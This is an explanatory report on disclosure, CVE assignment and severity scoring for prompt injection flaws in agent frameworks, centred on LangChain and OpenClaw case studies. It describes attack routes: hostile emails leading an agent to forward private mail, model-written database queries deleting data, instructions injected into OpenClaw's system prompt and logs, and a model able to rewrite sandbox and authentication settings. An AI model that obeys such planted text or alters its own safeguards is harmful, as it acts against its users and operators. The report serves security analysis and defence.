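# Vulnerability disclosure and CVE tracking for prompt injection in agent frameworks

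## How a software flaw gets a public record, and where prompt injection fits

A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent framework is a library or application that lets the model choose and call tools, which are functions that search a database, read a file, send a message or run code. The framework gives the model a list of tools, reads its reply, and runs whichever tool the reply names. Semantic Kernel, LangChain and CrewAI are well-known examples. Flaws in ordinary software go through an established process of private reports, public identifiers and alerts to users, most of it older than language models. Agent frameworks fit that process awkwardly because an attacker can reach their code through a model whose output nobody can fully predict.

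### One request, from user to tool and back

Microsoft built a small "hotel finder" agent with Semantic Kernel, its own open-source framework, to study this route. A user asks for hotels in Paris. The framework passes that text to the model along with a description of the available tools, here a search function that takes a city as its parameter. The model replies with a structured tool call containing the function's name and the value "Paris". The framework runs the function, which narrows the stored records to hotels in that city and ranks them by similarity to the request. The results go back to the model, which writes the answer the user sees.

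Everything between the model's first reply and the search results is ordinary code, but it works on a value the model produced. Anyone who can influence what the model reads may be able to influence that value.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it into the agent's own input. It is indirect when it arrives in content the model reads while working, such as an email, a web page or, in this case, a hotel's description, so the person using the agent may never see it. CIRCL's *CWE 1427*, a copy of an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, explains that this works because developers design models to treat all instructions as legitimate, so a model often cannot tell which ones are malicious.

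### Where the fault can lie

Suppose someone plants instructions in a hotel description, and a hotel-finding agent follows them and deletes a user's files. One can blame the model for following text it should have handled as data. One can blame the framework if its code used the model's output in a dangerous operation without checking it. Security engineers call the point where untrusted input takes effect a sink. Or one can blame the application, because its developers gave the agent the power to delete files, which it didn't need to find hotels.

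OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common security risks, has names for all of these. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the three categories: prompt injection is input that pushes a model beyond its intended controls, improper output handling is unsafe use of what the model returns, and excessive agency is a model having too much autonomy or too many permissions. A single incident can involve all three.

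Microsoft blamed its own framework for the flaws. The model had turned language into tool calls, as its designers intended, but the framework and its tools were wrong to trust the result. Microsoft advises treating any tool parameter the model can influence as if the attacker had written it. Its argument is more persuasive than the same argument from a company defending a model, because Microsoft is finding fault with its own product.

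Where the fault lies also determines who can repair it and how. A model developer can retrain the model to lower the odds that it follows planted text, though probably not to zero. An application developer can remove the agent's access to a tool. A framework's maintainers can change the code and release a new version, the kind of repair the public record system handles best.

### From private report to public alert

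In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately and the details come out after the maintainers have had time to fix it. GitHub's *Coordinated disclosure of security vulnerabilities* allows a reporter to go public after a period of time if the maintainers never answer or ask for too long a delay. Open-source projects hosted on GitHub can switch on a private reporting form, which by default requires a summary, details, a proof of concept and a statement of impact.

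The maintainers then triage the report, deciding whether it describes a real flaw and whether the flaw is theirs to fix. For prompt injection, the second question is often harder. Participants in a July forum on AI-assisted bug finding described duplicates, false positives and hallucinated findings, and said that open-source maintainers with few resources were absorbing much of the extra work (CVE Program, 2026).

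If the maintainers accept the report, they can open a draft advisory and work on the patch with the reporter in a temporary private copy of the code, as GitHub's *Repository security advisories* describes. From the draft, they can also request a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) ID, the public identifier for one vulnerability. Only a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) can assign one. There are more than 530 CNAs, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026), and many are software vendors. GitHub is also a CNA and had published over 7,000 identifiers in 2026 by August. It usually reviews a request within 72 hours, reserves an ID, and publishes the CVE record once the advisory is public. It cannot assign IDs for projects that another CNA covers.

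This last restriction follows from a "right of first refusal" in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026). The CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the product's vendor, must get the first chance to assign a CVE number. If the flaw is public and that CNA declines or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a body above it in the program, called a Root, must decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, have another CNA assign the number. If the flaw is private and the vendor says there is no vulnerability, the reporter has to open a dispute. A vendor's refusal is therefore easier to overcome once the flaw is public. MITRE, the nonprofit that acts as the program's secretariat, runs a "CNA of last resort" for products whose suppliers have no CNA. It prefers the supplier to make the request but will accept one from the finder.

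When the patch is ready, the maintainers release it and publish the advisory. GitHub reviews the advisory and adds it to a central database under an identifier that begins with GHSA. The CVE record also goes into the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which is run by NIST, the US standards agency. NIST used to aim to analyze every record, but submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and since April 15 it has added details only to priority cases (NIST, 2026). SecureWorld's *The NVD Course Correction* lists these as flaws that attackers are known to exploit, flaws in software in federal use, and flaws in critical software. NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the CNA has supplied one. A flaw in a small agent library may therefore have only the CNA's score in the NVD, or no score at all.

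The records overlap but differ in authorship and content. The table follows the accounts of the CVE Program, GitHub and NIST.

| Record | Who writes it | What it contains | Who can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE record | The CNA that assigned the number | At least one product, the type or cause of the flaw, a description in English and a public reference; fixed versions where possible | Anyone, preferably with the CNA first, then through the program's dispute procedure |
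| GitHub advisory | Usually the maintainers, with review by GitHub | The package, affected and patched versions, severity and impact; sometimes workarounds and credits | Anyone can propose a change to the database entry; GitHub's curators decide |
| NVD entry | NIST, starting from the CVE record | The CVE record and, for priority cases, a severity score and a list of products | Anyone can email NIST to request analysis or a separate score |

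When a CVE record is disputed, a CNA can reject it, for example after concluding that no vulnerability exists, or keep it with a "disputed" tag and an explanation. runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* counted 126 records with the tag among 31,103 for 2023, so open disagreement is either rare or rarely recorded. The CVE Board (2025), which governs the program, has discussed what to do about records that stay disputed permanently. Some members wanted a panel to make a final ruling, while others thought it more useful to show both positions and let readers judge by their own circumstances.

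### Why the identifier matters to someone on an old version

Most people who build on an agent framework install a version that works and do not follow its development. If the maintainers fix a flaw without labelling it as a security fix, these users have no particular reason to upgrade, while an attacker can read the code changes and work out what was wrong. GitHub says such unlabelled fixes are not uncommon and warns that they can cause problems downstream.

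Once an advisory is published, GitHub's alert service, Dependabot, can automatically notify the owners of projects that use the affected package, if they have turned alerts on. GitHub sends these alerts only for advisories it has reviewed. Entries imported automatically from the NVD start out unreviewed, so a CVE ID alone does not guarantee a warning. The advisory also needs to list a fixed version so that owners have a safe release to move to.

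The CVE rules partly reflect this need. A CNA should disclose a flaw and assign it a CVE number when people other than the supplier have to act or assess their risk. This clearly applies to users of a downloaded library. The company running a hosted service can often fix a flaw for everyone at once, so the case for a record is weaker. The CVE program does, however, have a tag for flaws in hosted services.

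### What the CVE Program counts as a vulnerability

Under the program's definition, a product has a vulnerability if it contains at least one weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers any circumstances in which someone can break a product's security policy, whether explicit or implicit. A project's own statements therefore carry some weight. If a framework's documentation promises that the model cannot reach files outside one folder, reaching them breaks an explicit policy. Without such a promise, people can argue about what the implicit policy was.

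The rules that took effect on August 25, 2026 contain no clause on prompt injection. They mention artificial intelligence once, to forbid CNAs from using the type of technology as the sole basis for an assignment decision. So "it's an AI problem" cannot by itself justify a refusal, or an assignment either. Several of the general rules still bear on agents:

- Getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation technique should not count as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. On a natural reading, slipping one malicious prompt past a filter that catches most of them earns no CVE.
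- Default settings that allow direct exploitation should count. A well-documented risky setting that an authorized user switched on should not, which moves the responsibility from the framework to the application.
- If a product is vulnerable because of how it uses another product's functionality, and a secure way of using that functionality exists, each vulnerable product gets its own CVE ID. If no secure way exists, a single ID covers them all.
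- If a patch leaves some insecurity behind, the CNA may treat the remainder as a new vulnerability.

The CVE Program also tells CNAs to err on the side of assigning a number if they still cannot decide after a good-faith effort. This tends to increase the number of records for prompt injection, although the rule on imperfect detection tends to reduce it. Whether a report gets a number depends largely on whether the reporter can point to specific code that does something wrong.

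More specific guidance has been slow to arrive. The program's AI Working Group surveyed views on what counts as an AI-related vulnerability, and the CVE Program (2025) described the answers as surprisingly mixed. By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook on when to assign CVE IDs, which covered prompt injection among other subjects. The group told the CVE Board that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. NVIDIA similarly argues that most CVEs proposed for models really describe flaws in the surrounding software, tampering in the supply chain, or statistical behavior such as memorized training data. It says application developers have to mitigate the statistical behavior by design. NVIDIA publishes models itself, so it has an interest in this argument, but the argument has practical merit because a CVE record works best when it can name a fixed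 version. The drawback is that a user harmed because a model followed planted text may find no record of that weakness.

CNAs assign CVE numbers to some prompt injection flaws. GCVE's *CWE 1427* reproduces the record of a flaw in GitLab, a code-hosting product, that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. Like other records, it lists the affected versions and the releases that fixed the flaw.

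### Severity scores and weakness labels

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a formula that gives a vulnerability a severity score from 0 to 10. It uses factors including how an attacker reaches the software, how difficult the attack is, whether it needs a login or a victim's action, and how much damage follows. The GitLab record, for example, lists the attack as possible over a network but high in complexity. GitHub's advisories group scores into low, moderate, high and critical. A high score does not mean that anybody is exploiting the flaw. GitHub separately displays an estimate of the probability that a flaw will be exploited in the next 30 days.

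The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogues types of flaw that thousands of programs might share, such as code injection (CWE-94) or SQL injection (CWE-89), whereas a CVE ID refers to one vulnerability in particular software. Prompt injection has its own entry, CWE-1427. CVE records must state the type or cause of the flaw and should do so with a CWE number. According to Shifat and colleagues, these labels describe the defect in the code well enough but leave out whether an attacker reached it through a model. For example, an advisory about a web form and one about an agent that read a hostile document can both carry CWE-94.

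### Regression tests, with and without a model

After fixing a flaw, developers usually add a regression test, an automated check that runs whenever the code changes and fails if the flaw returns. For ordinary code, the test simply passes a stored bad input to the function and checks that the function rejects it. The result should be the same every time if the code, input and settings are the same, so one run is enough to test that input.

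A test that includes a live model measures how often an attack works, because the same prompt can produce different tool calls on different runs. If an attack works once in fifty attempts, one replay will miss it 98% of the time, and ten independent replays will all miss it about 82% of the time. Even after a hundred replays with no successful attack, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That rate may be enough for an attacker who can send a thousand emails. If the provider updates the model, the old measurements may no longer apply.

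Developers can avoid this by taking the model out of the test. They write the malicious tool call by hand, pass it to the framework, and check that the code refuses it. The result is conclusive for the framework but doesn't cover the model. In most cases, this is still a payload-specific regression test, meaning one that replays a single known attack. A patch can pass it with a blocklist, which rejects named dangerous inputs, or an allowlist, which accepts only named safe ones. The test result would be the same, although the two patches could behave very differently when an attacker words the input another way.

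## LangChain: when prompt injection counts as the framework's flaw

LangChain is a family of open-source Python and JavaScript packages for building applications around language models. Tokarev (2026), in *LangDrained*, put total downloads of three of its Python packages at about 847 million by March 2026. That figure includes repeat installations, so the number of users is far smaller. A vulnerability record against LangChain still reaches many people, even when LangChain denies that its code is at fault, as it did with CVE-2025-46059.

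### A 9.8 that the supplier disputes

MITRE's *CVE-2025-46059* (2025) describes an indirect prompt injection vulnerability in GmailToolkit, a set of ready-made tools that let an agent work with a Gmail account. According to the description, a crafted email lets an attacker run arbitrary code. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-31216* (2025) credits the report to the GitHub user Jr61-Star. MITRE assigned the CVE number itself, apparently as CNA of last resort, reserving it on April 22, 2025 and publishing the record on July 29. The record originally cited an issue in LangChain's public repository and a write-up in the reporter's own repository. MITRE entered "n/a" for the vendor, product and version, and the description refers only to "langchain-ai v0.3.51". "langchain-ai" is the name of LangChain's GitHub account, which holds many packages.

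The score of 9.8 out of 10 came from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which adds data to other organizations' CVE records. CISA rated the flaw on the day of publication. It judged that an attacker could exploit the flaw over a network, with little difficulty, no login and no action by the victim, and could seriously damage confidentiality, integrity and availability. It also classified the flaw as code injection (CWE-94).

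LangChain then objected, and on August 3 MITRE added a "disputed" tag and a note saying that, according to the supplier, "the code-execution issue was introduced by user-written code" that did not follow LangChain's security practices. CISA's part of the record is still timestamped July 29, so its 9.8 score predates the objection, and CISA does not seem to have revisited it. NVD's *CVE-2025-46059 Detail* (2025) shows the dispute but no score from NIST, and the monitoring service Intruder lists the entry's NVD status as "Deferred".

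The objection covers only the code execution. In *Security Vulnerability*, a post on LangChain's forum, a user pasted a different description of the same CVE, in which instructions hidden in an email make the agent forward the victim's mail or send messages in the victim's name. That attack would not need code execution, because the agent would be using its email tools normally while following the attacker's instructions.

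### What a scanner shows

The forum user had found the CVE in the NVD and in Black Duck, a commercial scanner, and wanted a tentative date for a fixed release. Users who looked elsewhere will have seen something different. Red Hat, Tenable, Averlon and CVEfeed each have a page titled *CVE-2025-46059*. IBM (2025) published a bulletin for customers of its watsonx Orchestrate, and GCVE's *GHSA-3G6X-VQ45-V2JV* (2025) reproduces GitHub's entry.

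| Where a user looks | Severity | Sign of the dispute | Affected package and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE record (MITRE) | 9.8, from CISA | Tag and note | Product "n/a", no fixed version |
| NVD | No score from NIST | Label and note | No package listed |
| GitHub's entry (GCVE) | Critical | None in the text | Empty package list |
| Red Hat | 8.3, preliminary | None | No mitigation that meets its criteria |
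| Averlon | 9.8, critical | Note in the description | langchain-core |
| CVEfeed | 9.8, critical | Note in the description | No product listed, but advises updating |
| IBM | 9.8 | Note in the description | langchain_core; upgrade the IBM product to 5.2.1 |

Tenable also shows the "critical" rating at the top and mentions the dispute only at the end of the description. GitHub never reviewed its own entry, so Dependabot probably sent no alerts for it. Whether a company gets a warning therefore depends on which scanner it buys.

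The advice on updating is worse than the scores. Positive Technologies knows of no fixed version, while CVEfeed recommends updating to one. IBM told customers that its product contained a "vulnerable version" of langchain_core, LangChain's base package, but didn't explain what the upgrade changed. If LangChain is right, no update to LangChain can help, and users should instead check what their own code does with the model's output and what permissions the agent has. A scanner that matches package names and versions cannot detect the kind of user-written code that LangChain blames.

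### The rule in LangChain's disclosure program

LangChain now takes reports on its open-source projects through Intigriti, a company that hosts disclosure programs. LangChain states there that frameworks are not designed to protect against a model being manipulated through its inputs, so it accepts reports of prompt injection only when the injection is "the delivery mechanism for exploiting an actual vulnerability" in a framework's code. It also excludes flaws in the developer's own code, and considers it expected behavior for a framework to run developer-supplied code or integrations as designed. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, has a similar rule.

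CVE-2025-68664 qualifies because the flaw was in how langchain-core saved and reloaded data, which LangChain could fix. Prompt injection was only a way to get text to that flaw. LangChain paid $4,000 for the report, according to the security company Cyata.

The wording has changed. Under LangChain's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated on February 9, 2026, prompt injection "without demonstrated exploitability" was usually out of scope. Going by that phrase on its own, scope depended on whether the attack worked, whereas under the current rule it depends on where the fault lies. A researcher could show an agent being hijacked on every attempt and still fail the current test. The practical difference may be small, because the February policy also excluded problems that affect LangChain's users without a "LangChain-controlled vulnerability". But researchers can now see the requirement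 before they start work on a demonstration.

Two other exclusions affect agent research in particular. The first rules out flaws that appear only under non-default settings, whether the developer configured the application insecurely or relaxed a secure default. This fits the CVE Program's rule on well-documented risky settings. It is harder to reconcile with LangChain's request, on the same page, for flaws in "the configurations developers commonly use", since a common configuration need not be the default. LangChain does not explain whether flaws are in scope when they depend on a setting that is popular but off by default.

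The second excludes reports generated mainly by AI or automated tools "without manual validation and a working proof of concept". The February policy refused all AI-generated submissions. The newer version makes more sense because models can find real flaws, and the validation requirement still shifts the work of checking from the maintainers to the sender.

On December 5, 2026, the page showed 190 submissions, of which LangChain had accepted 25, or about 13%. Some of the others were still awaiting a decision, and new reports had arrived the day before. The page does not break submissions down by type, so it is unclear how many were rejected under the prompt injection rule. The page describes "a responsible disclosure program without bounties" but also lists $13,250 in payouts, averaging $631, which works out to 21 payments. The most likely explanation is that LangChain used to pay bounties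 and stopped. The February policy offered rewards, and LangChain's proposed security file with the same wording set them at $500 to $4,000 for serious open-source flaws. LangChain's *Security policy* still calls the Intigriti program a "bug bounty program".

Participants also agree not to discuss vulnerability information without prior written consent, and the page gives no date after which they may publish without it. A researcher who reports through Intigriti and disagrees with the verdict has therefore given up the leverage of publication under the CVE rules. Jr61-Star's case was more public, with an issue in LangChain's repository and a CVE number from MITRE.

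### Threat-model files

A threat model states what software protects, against whom, and what it leaves others to protect. LangChain tells researchers that some of its repositories contain a THREAT_MODEL.md file, which lists trust boundaries (the points where data passes from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one) and the risks LangChain has already accepted. These files could also matter outside LangChain, because a CNA can treat them as the product's explicit security policy.

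*docs: add threat model for deepagents monorepo* (Kennedy, 2026), a March 2026 draft from LangChain's staff, maps nine components and six threats for a LangChain package that gives agents access to files, web requests and a command line. It puts prompt injection that leads to arbitrary tool execution out of scope, because the project controls neither the model nor the hostile content a user exposes it to. The draft limits the project's responsibility to providing approval gates, which by default make a person confirm a dangerous action before the framework carries it out.

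A reviewer asked why this was outside the threat model, since injection interacts with many other components. Kennedy answered that LangChain does not restrict which models developers use, so it cannot guarantee their accuracy or safety. That is a fair answer about the model, but it makes the approval gate more important. A comment beside the draft's list of protections against harmful shell commands questioned whether "it" existed in either the main library or the command-line tool. The gate is first on that list, but it is unclear which protection the comment meant. If the gate was missing, LangChain had not yet fulfilled its responsibility as it defined it.

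Kennedy's April 2026 proposal covers langchain-core and the main langchain package. Under it, model output is untrusted when it enters the framework, but the framework checks only the structure of a tool's arguments and does not control their meaning. One tool passes model-written commands to a shell without validating them, "by design", and leaves isolation to separate execution policies. On that basis, the tool running a harmful command would be an accepted risk, but a command escaping its isolation would probably count as a flaw.

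AI agents wrote both April documents, and Kennedy added that source-code analysis had validated every finding, which is much the same standard that LangChain sets for outsiders. Under the langchain-core draft, users who opted in to Jinja2, a template format that LangChain runs in a restricted environment, accepted the remaining risk. A human reviewer objected that the environment "isn't that sandboxed" and that most users do not know this. The objection applies to the exclusion of non-default settings generally, because choosing a setting moves responsibility to the developer only if the developer understands what the setting does.

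### CVE-2024-7042, an accepted flaw

A 2024 report of a similar attack route, through LangChain's GraphCypherQAChain, had a different outcome. GraphCypherQAChain is a ready-made component that answers questions about a graph database, which stores records and the links between them. The model turns a user's question into a query in the database language Cypher, the component runs the query, and the model turns the result into an answer. Someone who can steer the model can therefore steer the query and, if the database login has broad enough permissions, delete data or read another customer's.

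A researcher called liadlevy reported this through huntr, a bounty platform for AI software that is also a CNA. Protect AI's *Prompt Injection Leading to SQL Injection in GraphCypherQAChain Class* (2024) dates the public report to September 26, 2024. huntr assigned CVE-2024-7042 to the JavaScript version and published the record on October 29. NVD's *CVE-2024-7042 Detail* (2024) has no dispute label and classifies the flaw as SQL injection, the nearest established category. The Python version got its own number, CVE-2024-8309, and huntr's *langchain-ai / langchain* lists a $125 bounty for it.

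Severity scores can be far apart even when nobody disputes the flaw. huntr gave the JavaScript flaw 4.9, treating the attack as local and difficult, according to OpenCVE's *Prompt Injection in langchain-ai/langchainjs Leading to SQL Injection* (2024). NIST gave it 9.8, treating the attack as easy and possible over a network, according to Enginsight's *CVE-2024-7042*. In the March discussion, Kennedy noted that CVSS scores a library for its worst-case use, whereas LangChain's reward policy is based on realistic impact in common deployments. A library flaw can therefore be rated critical in a vulnerability database and earn little from a bounty program, even when both apply their own methods correctly.

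It is unclear which code change, if any, fixed the flaw. GitLab's *CVE-2024-7042* (2024) lists version 0.3.3 of the JavaScript community package as safe and links to a code change. SentinelOne's *CVE-2024-7042* describes that change as work on a different integration, LanceDB. If so, the record cites the wrong patch. Protect AI calls the issue patched but lists "N/A" for both the fixed version and the patch. A separate change on September 17, 2024, *docs: Adds warnings to cypher chain about credentials*, concerns this component. It added warnings to the documentation and code comments that the database login should have only the permissions it needs. It did not change how the component runs, so a developer who upgraded to satisfy a scanner may have gained little more than a warning.

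LangChain went further in Python. Its reference page for *GraphCypherQAChain* describes a "forced user opt-in", a setting that developers must switch on to acknowledge that the component can make dangerous requests. The setting is off by default in LangChain's source code. Protect AI had suggested such a flag as one of its remedies. The opt-in prevents accidental use, but once a developer switches it on, the model can write the same queries as before.

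huntr's list also contains similar reports that went nowhere. It marks one about prompt injection leading to code execution as "informative", and does the same with one about SQL injection through create_sql_agent, a LangChain function for building agents that query ordinary databases. The titles do not show how good the evidence was. Still, a function that lets a model write SQL and a component that lets a model write Cypher have much the same design, and only the second earned a CVE.

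### Who should answer for the application

LangChain's case against counting every successful prompt injection as its own flaw is that its maintainers cannot see the applications people build, choose their models or limit their database logins. In their security policy, they tell developers to assume that a model may use any credentials in any way the permissions allow, and to combine protections such as read-only access and isolation. If every successful injection counted against the framework, any library with an email tool would have a vulnerability that no new version could fix. A CVE record for such a vulnerability, like CVE-2025-46059, alarms people but does little to help them.

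Still, LangChain decides which components it ships and how they behave by default. Its *Build a Question Answering application over a Graph Database* teaches developers to run model-written queries, and concedes that narrow permissions "will mitigate though not eliminate" the risk. Similar designs also appear elsewhere. Flowise, a visual tool for building agents, has a component with the same name, and Corgea, a security company, described how an attacker could run arbitrary database commands through it. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) calls agent security a "shared responsibility" and lists tool authorization among the design choices that can contain or amplify an attack. The Forum is an industry body, and sharing responsibility suits the companies that build models, but a framework can plainly help with tool authorization.

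GitLab's *CVE-2026-55615* (2026) concerns another framework, Langroid, whose Neo4j agent also sent model-written queries straight to the database. The record attributes the flaw to missing validation, the lack of an allowlist of statement types and the lack of a gate. A framework can provide all three without knowing anything about the application. Maintainers who cannot control the model therefore have good reason to refuse responsibility for what it writes, but only a weak excuse for running its output unchecked.

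LangChain's rule excludes the claim of code execution in CVE-2025-46059, which seems right on the public evidence. Nobody has identified a line of LangChain's code that runs the attacker's commands, and LangChain attributes that step to the user's code. Under the CVE rules, if the toolkit can be used safely, the CVE ID belongs to the application that used it unsafely. LangChain's rule also excludes the forwarded emails, because the toolkit would be sending mail as designed. That is harder to accept, since forwarding private mail is a serious harm and a confirmation step before sending could prevent much of it. But the lack of such a step is a design weakness and does not justify a severity score of 9.8 for code injection.

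CVE-2024-7042 is a closer call, but the original default is better read as a flaw. The component would run any query the model wrote, including deletions, without asking the developer to accept that risk. Under the CVE rules, defaults that allow direct exploitation also count as flaws. The sink is in framework code, because LangChain's own component ran the query and a developer only had to connect a database. LangChain could still call this expected behavior, since the component is meant to run model-written queries.

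In the Python version, developers must now opt in to a documented, dangerous setting to use the component. LangChain could therefore now reject the report it paid for in 2024, on the grounds that the flaw affects only a non-default configuration.

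## OpenClaw: advisories from a project that excludes prompt injection alone

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on its user's machine. According to its trust page, it can run shell commands, read and write files, fetch web pages, schedule tasks, and send messages through services such as WhatsApp and Slack. Like LangChain's maintainers, OpenClaw's reject reports that show only that a model was manipulated. But they have published hundreds of GitHub advisories, several of them about prompt injection, so OpenClaw provides far more evidence of which reports are accepted under such a rule and which are not.

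### A trusted operator and an untrusted model

OpenClaw's central process, the gateway, connects the chat services, the model and the tools. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* gives each gateway a single trust boundary. Anyone who can authenticate to the gateway or edit its configuration counts as a trusted operator. OpenClaw considers it expected behavior if one operator can read another's conversations on a shared gateway. It recommends that people who don't trust each other run separate gateways, preferably on separate machines or accounts. OpenClaw's *Security* (2026), a guide from February, assumed a single user, but the current documentation also allows for a team whose members trust one another.

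In its security policy, OpenClaw calls the model "not a trusted principal" and tells readers to assume that injected content can manipulate it. Protection has to come instead from control of the machine and its configuration, authentication, rules on which tools the agent may use, sandboxing (running commands in an isolated environment), and approval before a command runs. Operators should decide first who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and consider the model last. According to OpenClaw, most failures are simple cases in which someone messages the bot and the bot does what they ask.

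### How the exclusion changed

OpenClaw (2026) added its first list of exclusions on January 30, according to the commit dates in a mirror of its repository. The list included "Prompt injection attacks", without qualification. OpenClaw kept that wording in version 2026.2.22, dated February 23 in its changelog (2026).

A later version contained two conflicting rules. One list still excluded all prompt injection attacks, but another described the usual false positive as an injection "without a boundary bypass". Under these rules, an injection that escaped a sandbox could have been considered either in or out of scope. The maintainers then settled on the narrower exclusion, which rules out only injections that don't bypass a policy, authentication or sandbox boundary. The current documentation has the same rule.

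The maintainers were already working this way before they changed the policy's wording. On February 17 and 18, while the policy still excluded prompt injection without qualification, they published an advisory on "indirect prompt injection" through log files and another on text injected into the model's prompts. The new wording gave researchers a reason to report flaws that the old wording seemed to rule out.

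OpenClaw's maintainers still say on the project's trust page that "Nothing is out of scope". The list below that statement names parts of the project, such as the mobile apps and the marketplace for add-on skills, so the maintainers probably mean that they accept reports about every component, but not every type of attack. A researcher who reads only that page could easily think that prompt injection alone is in scope.

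### Where the line falls in practice

According to OSV's *GHSA-2qj5-gwg2-xwc4* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source flaws, OpenClaw used to copy the path of its working folder into the system prompt without sanitizing it. The system prompt holds the standing instructions a model receives before any user message, so a specially named folder could add an attacker's instructions to them. Since version 2026.2.15, OpenClaw has removed control characters and line separators from the path first.

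In this case, OpenClaw's own code had put together text that didn't keep data separate from instructions. None of the five protections clearly failed, and no one got past a login or out of a sandbox. The maintainers treated the report as a vulnerability, probably because they could fix that code without changing the model.

A related flaw involved the label OpenClaw uses to mark some of the events it passes to the model as trusted system events. GitLab's *GHSA-gfmx-pph7-g46x* (2026) explains that output from less trusted background processes could get the same label, which allowed prompt injection into the agent's later turns. Nobody can be sure how much weight a model gives such a label, but the code failed to separate trusted from untrusted input regardless of what the model did next.

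The maintainers found much the same mistake in the handling of scheduled tasks. In that advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *GHSA-57r2-h2wj-g887* (2026), they wrote that the flaw could strengthen prompt injection but "does not directly bypass gateway auth, tool policy, or sandboxing". A literal reading of their policy would have let them close the report without action, but they fixed the labels and published an advisory. The exclusion limits what outsiders can demand of the maintainers, but they can still choose to publish advisories for issues it covers.

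CIRCL's *GHSA-G27F-9QJV-22PM* (2026) describes the log flaw. When a connection to the gateway closed early, versions before 2026.2.13 logged certain details that the connecting program had supplied about itself, without cleaning them or limiting their length. The program did not have to authenticate first. Authentication is the closest match among OpenClaw's boundaries, since it kept unauthenticated programs out but still let their text into the log. The gateway now cleans and shortens these values before logging them.

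The text is harmless unless a model reads the log. eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw Flaw Enables AI Log Poisoning Risk* quotes the maintainers as saying that "impact is limited" for users who don't feed logs to a model or other automation. That offers limited reassurance, because OpenClaw can read its own logs when troubleshooting. Eye Security, which reported the flaw, noticed it because its own OpenClaw assistant had started doing this to work out what was misconfigured.

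The last case concerns a tool that OpenClaw gives agents for changing the gateway's settings. A guard blocks changes to sensitive settings, but it did not cover several of them, including sandbox policy, authentication and the list of enabled plugins, according to GitLab's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026). Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-37322* records that the maintainers blocked a wider set of settings in version 2026.4.20.

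The longer blocklist was still incomplete. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026) covers the remaining gap. The maintainers closed it in version 2026.4.23 by switching to an allowlist, so the model can change only the settings they have named. Before that, a compromised model could make lasting changes to command execution, network behavior and credentials, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-45006* (2026). The boundary between the model and the operator had failed. This boundary matters more than the others because an agent that can rewrite the configuration can turn off many of the remaining protections.

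A regression test based on the settings named in the earlier advisory would presumably have passed on version 2026.4.20, even though the model could still change other settings.

### Advisories without a CVE

These six advisories differ in severity and in whether they have a CVE, and the two do not go together.

| Flaw | Advisory | Severity | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folder path in the system prompt | GHSA-2qj5-gwg2-xwc4 | High (8.6) | CVE-2026-27001 |
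| Background output labelled as trusted | GHSA-gfmx-pph7-g46x | High (7.3) | None known |
| Scheduled-task output labelled as trusted | GHSA-57r2-h2wj-g887 | Low | CVE-2026-44999 |
| Strangers' text in logs | GHSA-g27f-9qjv-22pm | Limited unless a model or other automation reads the logs | None known |
| Settings missing from the blocklist | GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc | Medium (6.0) | CVE-2026-45001 |
| Settings still missing after the first fix | GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr | High | CVE-2026-45006 |

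Of the two labelling flaws, the one that OpenClaw rated low has a CVE, according to Corgea, while a copy of GitHub's *GHSA-gfmx-pph7-g46x* lists "No known CVE" for the one rated high. The February cases also differ, and timing does not explain why. GitHub assigned a CVE to the folder-path flaw and published the record on February 19, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-27001* (2026). The log flaw became public that week, but Snyk's *Improper Output Neutralization for Logs* (2026) lists its CVE as "not available".

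The explanation may be that the maintainers did not request a CVE number for every advisory. Outside organizations can also supply CVE records. VulnCheck, a security company and CNA, did so for another OpenClaw flaw, as GCVE's *CVE-2026-53825* (2026) shows.

Whether users learn of these flaws depends mainly on which tools they use. GitHub reviewed the advisory on background output, so Dependabot can send alerts about it, and Snyk lists the log flaw even though it has no CVE number. But a company that relies only on the NVD would see neither flaw.

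Researchers have counted OpenClaw's advisories, but not how many of them have a CVE. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) found 470 between January 31 and April 15. The first 73 came from a coordinated audit, and another 150 followed in the last twelve days of February, while the maintainers were still merging patches for the first batch. About two-thirds of the 470 concerned the gateway's network interface, the channels that receive messages, or the code that controls which commands may run. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) collected 602 published advisories through May 15, an average of almost six a day. More have followed since.

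Counts of CVE records are harder to interpret. NixOS's *Nixpkgs security tracker*, which serves a Linux distribution, matches 503 records to the OpenClaw package. These can't be treated as covering 84% of the 602 advisories, because the two counts cover different periods and nobody has checked that each record corresponds to one of those advisories. GitHub's database also contains duplicates, such as the withdrawn second entry for the scheduled-task flaw in Corgea's *GHSA-m5j2-r859-r5cv*. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, found that trackers reported different totals because they grouped records differently. It is only safe to conclude that hundreds of CVE records exist and that some advisories, including serious ones, have none.

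### Machine-generated reports and no bounty budget

OpenClaw has "no bug bounty program and no budget for paid reports", though its maintainers say on the trust page that they will consider payment case by case for critical and high-severity findings. The page also gives a target of seven days for fixing critical flaws. The maintainers name Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, as the person responsible for security and trust.

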